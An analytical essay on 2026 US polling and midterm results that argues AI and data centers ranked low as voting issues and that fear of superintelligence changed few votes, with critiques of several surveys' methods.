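In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% of likely voters named AI as one of the country's two biggest issues. Voters in dozens of towns restricted data centers in the November midterms, but there is no good evidence that views on superintelligence changed many votes.

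### Why a large majority can be weak

Public opinion puts pressure on politicians when voters rank the issue highly, know where the candidates stand, and would change their vote over it. If any of these conditions is missing, a politician can ignore a large majority without losing many votes.

A smaller group that cares more can even outweigh the majority. In the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of adults would not build superhuman AI now, and 16% were content for development to go ahead. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one in 20 of the majority would vote on this issue, and one in three of the minority:

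64% × 1/20 ≈ 3%

16% × 1/3 ≈ 5%

A candidate would then gain about 2 points by siding with the minority. Nobody has measured these shares, and the majority may well care more. But without those measurements, a candidate can't tell from the 64% which position wins votes.

### Where AI ranks

Pew Research Center's 2008 comparison showed that an issue can score much higher when voters choose from a list than when they answer in their own words. Almost any issue can score well when voters are asked only how important it is, because they don't have to choose it over other issues, as they do with a list.

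Echelon Insights asked 1,012 likely voters to pick the biggest issue, then the second biggest, from a list of 16 in random order. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, which tied it with taxes and drug abuse for tenth place. Cost of living ranked first, with 46% across both choices. In the same survey, 43% thought AI would be more harmful than helpful for humanity, so many people who expect harm from AI still chose other issues as the biggest.

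The ranking was still low in the autumn. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% called AI data centers the country's most important issue. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports the same share in a survey that the polling firm TrueDot ran days before the election. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI came last when the Republican firm Cygnal asked after the election what had driven people's votes.

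| Poll, 2026 | What people ranked or chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, early in the year | Importance of 39 issues | AI 29th |
| The Argument, in Jain, May–June | Their two top issues | AI 6% |
| Echelon Insights, June | The country's biggest issue | AI 1% |
| NBC News, in Reason, October | The country's most important issue | AI data centers 3% |
| TrueDot, in Lundry, October | The most important issue in their vote | Data centers 3%, 14th of 15 |
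| Cygnal, in Mills, November | What drove their vote | AI 1%, last |

Blue Rose Research, whose question wording ITIF disputed, also found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year. This is consistent with AI ranking 29th, because issues near the bottom have the most room to rise. The table doesn't show whether the rise continued, because the polls asked about different things and the differences between 1%, 3% and 6% are small.

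The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters allows a check on whether fear of extinction makes people rank AI higher. Jain reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that 25% of all voters thought so but didn't rank AI as an important issue. If that means leaving AI out of their top two, then

27% − 25% = 2%

both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, the share was 4% out of 73%, or between 5% and 6%. Rounding could account for the whole difference. Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether people treated it as a leading issue, and about two-thirds of those who did rank it highly had some other reason.

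The headline on Jain's article is too strong in describing these voters as people who "don't care", because leaving AI out of their top two issues shows only that they ranked two others higher. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their lives. Some voters may also think extinction is far off, or doubt that any candidate could prevent it.

### Bills, jobs and children

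AI could become a leading issue without demand for a ban on superintelligence increasing, because most of the AI concerns in election polling are about things that affect people's lives more directly. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* expected AI to affect voters mainly through data centers and worker protection.

In the Echelon Insights survey, 62% opposed a data center for AI in their community, more than the 57% who opposed a nuclear power plant. A data center for online searches and video streaming was opposed by 53%, so mentioning AI added 9 points to what was already a majority. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI.

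Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% favored a pause. Only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, so at least a quarter wanted development to continue but didn't support a data center near them.

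The two concerns overlap for some people. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* links opposition mainly to the cost of living, but also to fears about jobs and a lack of human agency. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that worry about AI's environmental impact had grown over the year in AP-NORC's polling. Limiting water or electricity use would address that worry without affecting the kind of AI that companies build.

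Blue Rose Research found that 79% of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. A ban on superintelligence would do little for workers whom narrower AI can replace, such as the truck driver who feared self-driving trucks.

### The Institute for Family Studies survey

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tried to measure directly whether a candidate's position on AI affects support. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, with a national sample and larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. The institute had itself warned publicly against preemption, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI.

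Toscano and Stone write that they worded every question as neutrally as possible, but several respondents complained in the comment box that the survey favored the AI industry, and one called it "clearly biased pro-AI". They treat the complaints as evidence that the survey wasn't slanted against AI companies. This evidence is weak because people who write comments tend to have strong views, and because Toscano and Stone counted only dozens of negative comments and didn't code them systematically.

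The questions look fairly balanced, with some exceptions. One asked respondents to describe AI as a big threat (36%), concerning (35%), intriguing (21%) or exciting (8%). The reported 71% with a negative view is the sum of the first two answers. But there was no neutral answer, and a person can easily find AI both concerning and intriguing.

The survey also asked whether people agreed with statements by well-known people, without naming them. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI builders must cultivate moral discernment. Respondents were split on the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilization has created, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. The contrast is partly due to the choice of quotations, since few people object to moral discernment. More people agreed (38%) than disagreed (18%) with a milder claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman about the gains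 from faster scientific progress. Toscano and Stone infer that Americans may be excited about AI's "limited, scientific uses", which is close to what campaigners mean by controllable AI. But Altman's statement didn't limit AI to science, and he wrote it in an essay on the approach of superintelligence.

To study vote choice, the authors ran a randomized experiment. Each respondent read about one candidate for Congress in their district, either a Democrat or a Republican, who held one of three positions:

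- supporting laws that make AI companies liable for harms to children
- supporting limits on state regulation of AI
- supporting faster permits for power generation for AI data centers

Respondents then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The authors calculated a net score for each position by subtracting the share who answered "less likely" from the share who answered "more likely". This score is not the share of voters who would vote against a candidate over AI. A net score of −10 could mean that 10% answered "less likely" and nobody answered "more likely", or that 50% answered "less likely" and 40% answered "more likely".

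Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Backing preemption cost Republican candidates in the most pro-Trump states support among voters aligned with either party, but did not hurt Republican candidates in other states. Supporting faster permits hurt candidates among Democratic voters, while Republican voters nationally were roughly neutral. The study concludes that "absolutely no pro-AI positions" are winners for elected officials.

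Random assignment makes the comparison between positions credible. The finer breakdowns are less reliable because splitting 6,200 people by position, candidate's party, voter's leaning and type of state leaves an average of about 170 per group. The margin of error on a net score for a group that small could easily exceed 10 points.

Randomization can't show how much these answers would matter in a real election, where voters know a candidate's party, record and other positions. The experiment also didn't compare AI with an established issue such as taxes or abortion. Toscano and Stone advise taking reports of vote-shifting "with a grain of salt", though they write in their introduction that voters are willing to vote against candidates over AI.

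None of the three positions concerned superintelligence. The closest question was a separate one on penalties, in which 69% would hold a company liable if its AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% would if a chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Support for punishing a company after the harm doesn't imply support for prohibiting the system beforehand.

### Polls in contested districts and states

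The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) covers polls of ten House districts in January and eight states with competitive Senate races in February. A small shift in votes in these places could decide who controls Congress. The report found large majorities for safety standards. In the Senate states, 55% of voters were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, while 19% were more excited.

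The location of these polls makes the results sound more important to elections than they are. The AI Policy Institute's House questionnaire asked how people had voted in 2020 and 2024, but not how important AI was to them or whether it would affect their vote in 2026. After reading an argument on each side, 76% of respondents supported a bill requiring safety tests before the most powerful AI systems are released. A member of Congress from one of those districts would learn that voting for the bill is unlikely to offend many people, but not whether voting against it would hurt them in an election.

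Agreement between Democratic and Republican voters may also reduce the issue's effect on votes. In the House districts, 85% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans preferred safety standards to no regulation. If both candidates endorse standards, a voter who cares about them has no reason to choose one over the other without knowing whose standards are stricter or who is more likely to act. On AI, 39% of adults trust neither party.

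### Why people overstate one issue

TrueDot's October survey, which OpenAI paid for, included an experiment on how people report their reasons for voting. It randomly split 1,952 registered voters in half. One half answered how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% chose "a lot" or "some". The other half first answered whether those positions influenced their vote at all, and only those who said yes were asked how much. In that half, 33% reported an influence.

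The 24-point gap is far larger than chance would produce with nearly 1,000 people in each half. Asking "how much" the issue mattered implies that it mattered at least somewhat, which makes "some" an easy answer. People can more readily say no when asked whether it mattered at all. OpenAI's interest in data centers looking unimportant to voters can't explain a difference between two halves of the same survey. The lower figure isn't necessarily the true one, since some people may say no to avoid a follow-up question.

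Blue Rose Research's deck has a smaller example of how naming an issue can affect poll responses. In it, 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned that this would happen *because of AI*. The second figure shouldn't be higher, since losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. Naming a cause probably made the loss easier to imagine.

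Questions about vote choice add another problem, because people often don't know why they vote as they do. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centers can sincerely say the issue influenced their vote, even if they would have voted for the Democrat anyway. Questions about a future vote are even harder to answer, because respondents have to imagine a candidate they know only one thing about. These problems also apply to superintelligence, probably more strongly, because fewer people have thought about it.

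### Data centers on the ballot

The best evidence of how voters behave comes from local ballot measures. Lundry, who ran an online tracker of them, counted 47 on data centers in ten states on November 3, 2026. The side that wanted restrictions won 46, with a median of about 77% of the vote. Voters rejected all 13 measures in which a yes vote meant allowing a data center. Mills and Reason both count 41 measures, but Mills lists one exception and Reason lists two.

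These landslides are consistent with only 3% of people calling data centers their top issue. A local referendum decides one question by itself, so someone who ranks data centers 14th can vote on them without giving up another priority. In a race for Congress, the same person has to weigh data centers against inflation, immigration and party loyalty. A majority can therefore win a referendum easily while hardly affecting who gets elected.

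Campaigners against superintelligence might do better with ballot measures than with candidate elections, since many states let citizens put proposed laws to a vote. But a statewide measure would face well-funded opposition, and polling on California's SB 1047 suggests that a hostile description can greatly reduce support.

Lundry also found that restrictions averaged 78% in votes on blanket bans, compared with 51% in votes on process rules that didn't mention data centers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the AI Policy Institute's June result, in which two-thirds preferred safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI, because each town voted on its own measure and nobody chose between a ban and a procedure. The difference between the two results is consistent with the institute's finding that a ban on data centers kept more of its support than a ban on AI when voters were offered a regulated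 alternative.

The towns weren't a random sample either. Ohio had 21 of the 47 measures, and the 47 together drew roughly 260,000 votes. Measures probably reached the ballot mostly where people were already angry about a project.

### The races for Congress and governor

Exit polls show widespread opposition to data centers but differ on how much it mattered. In NBC News' exit poll, 56% of those voting for Congress rated AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor in their choice. In the AP Voter Poll, about one in four called AI data centers "crucial". PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that the poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states and that about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country.

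NBC's 56% is much less impressive next to its other results. Lundry reports that 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. Adding up all five gives

90% + 89% + 74% + 73% + 56% = 382%

so the average voter gave crucial or major weight to nearly four of these five issues. AI and data centers came last among them. Reason's subheading, that a majority told exit pollsters data centers were "a top issue", turns a factor among several into a leading one.

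CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) states that opposition to data centers benefited Democrats, because most opponents backed Democratic candidates. That doesn't show that anyone switched their vote, since a group with so many Democrats would mostly vote Democratic anyway. Lundry reports that in the same exit poll, 87% of Democrats opposed a data center in their community, compared with 62% of Republicans. According to CBS News, the Republicans who opposed data centers still voted predominantly for Republicans.

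The campaign group Climate Power published an exit poll by Hart Research in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). An advantage on an issue means that more people prefer that party's approach, but they may not base their votes on it.

Several candidates who campaigned against data centers won. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new data center approvals. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia took similar positions in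 their platforms.

But Democrats did well across the country, with an unpopular Republican president in office, so some candidates would have won on almost any platform. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the parties differed less on the issue. Abbott, for example, had grown more skeptical of them before the election. Campaigns choose where to run these ads, so the comparison can't show that the message itself lost votes.

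Cygnal's result best summarizes how AI as a whole figured in the election. One percent of respondents said AI drove their vote, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters can want the winner to pursue a policy even if it didn't decide their vote.

### Nothing measurable on superintelligence

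The headline of Mousicos's late October article on Bryson Gillette's survey suggested that superintelligent AI could affect how Americans voted the following week. The election results don't show whether it did. All 47 local measures that Lundry tracked were about data centers, and none of the exit-poll results above separates superintelligence from other concerns. NBC's 56% could include both voters who fear extinction and voters who fear higher electricity bills.

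Some voters' anger resembles the campaigners' complaint that nobody asked the public. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited data centers themselves. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser quoted by Mills, heard from voters who felt the world was "less and less in their control". But voters who want a say over AI could favor almost any policy on it.

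Low salience may not last. Reason describes data centers as practically a non-issue as recently as 2025, but by November 2026 they were losing almost every local vote. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade didn't reveal how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022. In both cases, voters reacted to something they could see or feel. Superintelligence hasn't been built, so they have nothing similar to react to. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to voters. Waiting for one could be too late if, as some campaigners fear, people lose control of superintelligence permanently.
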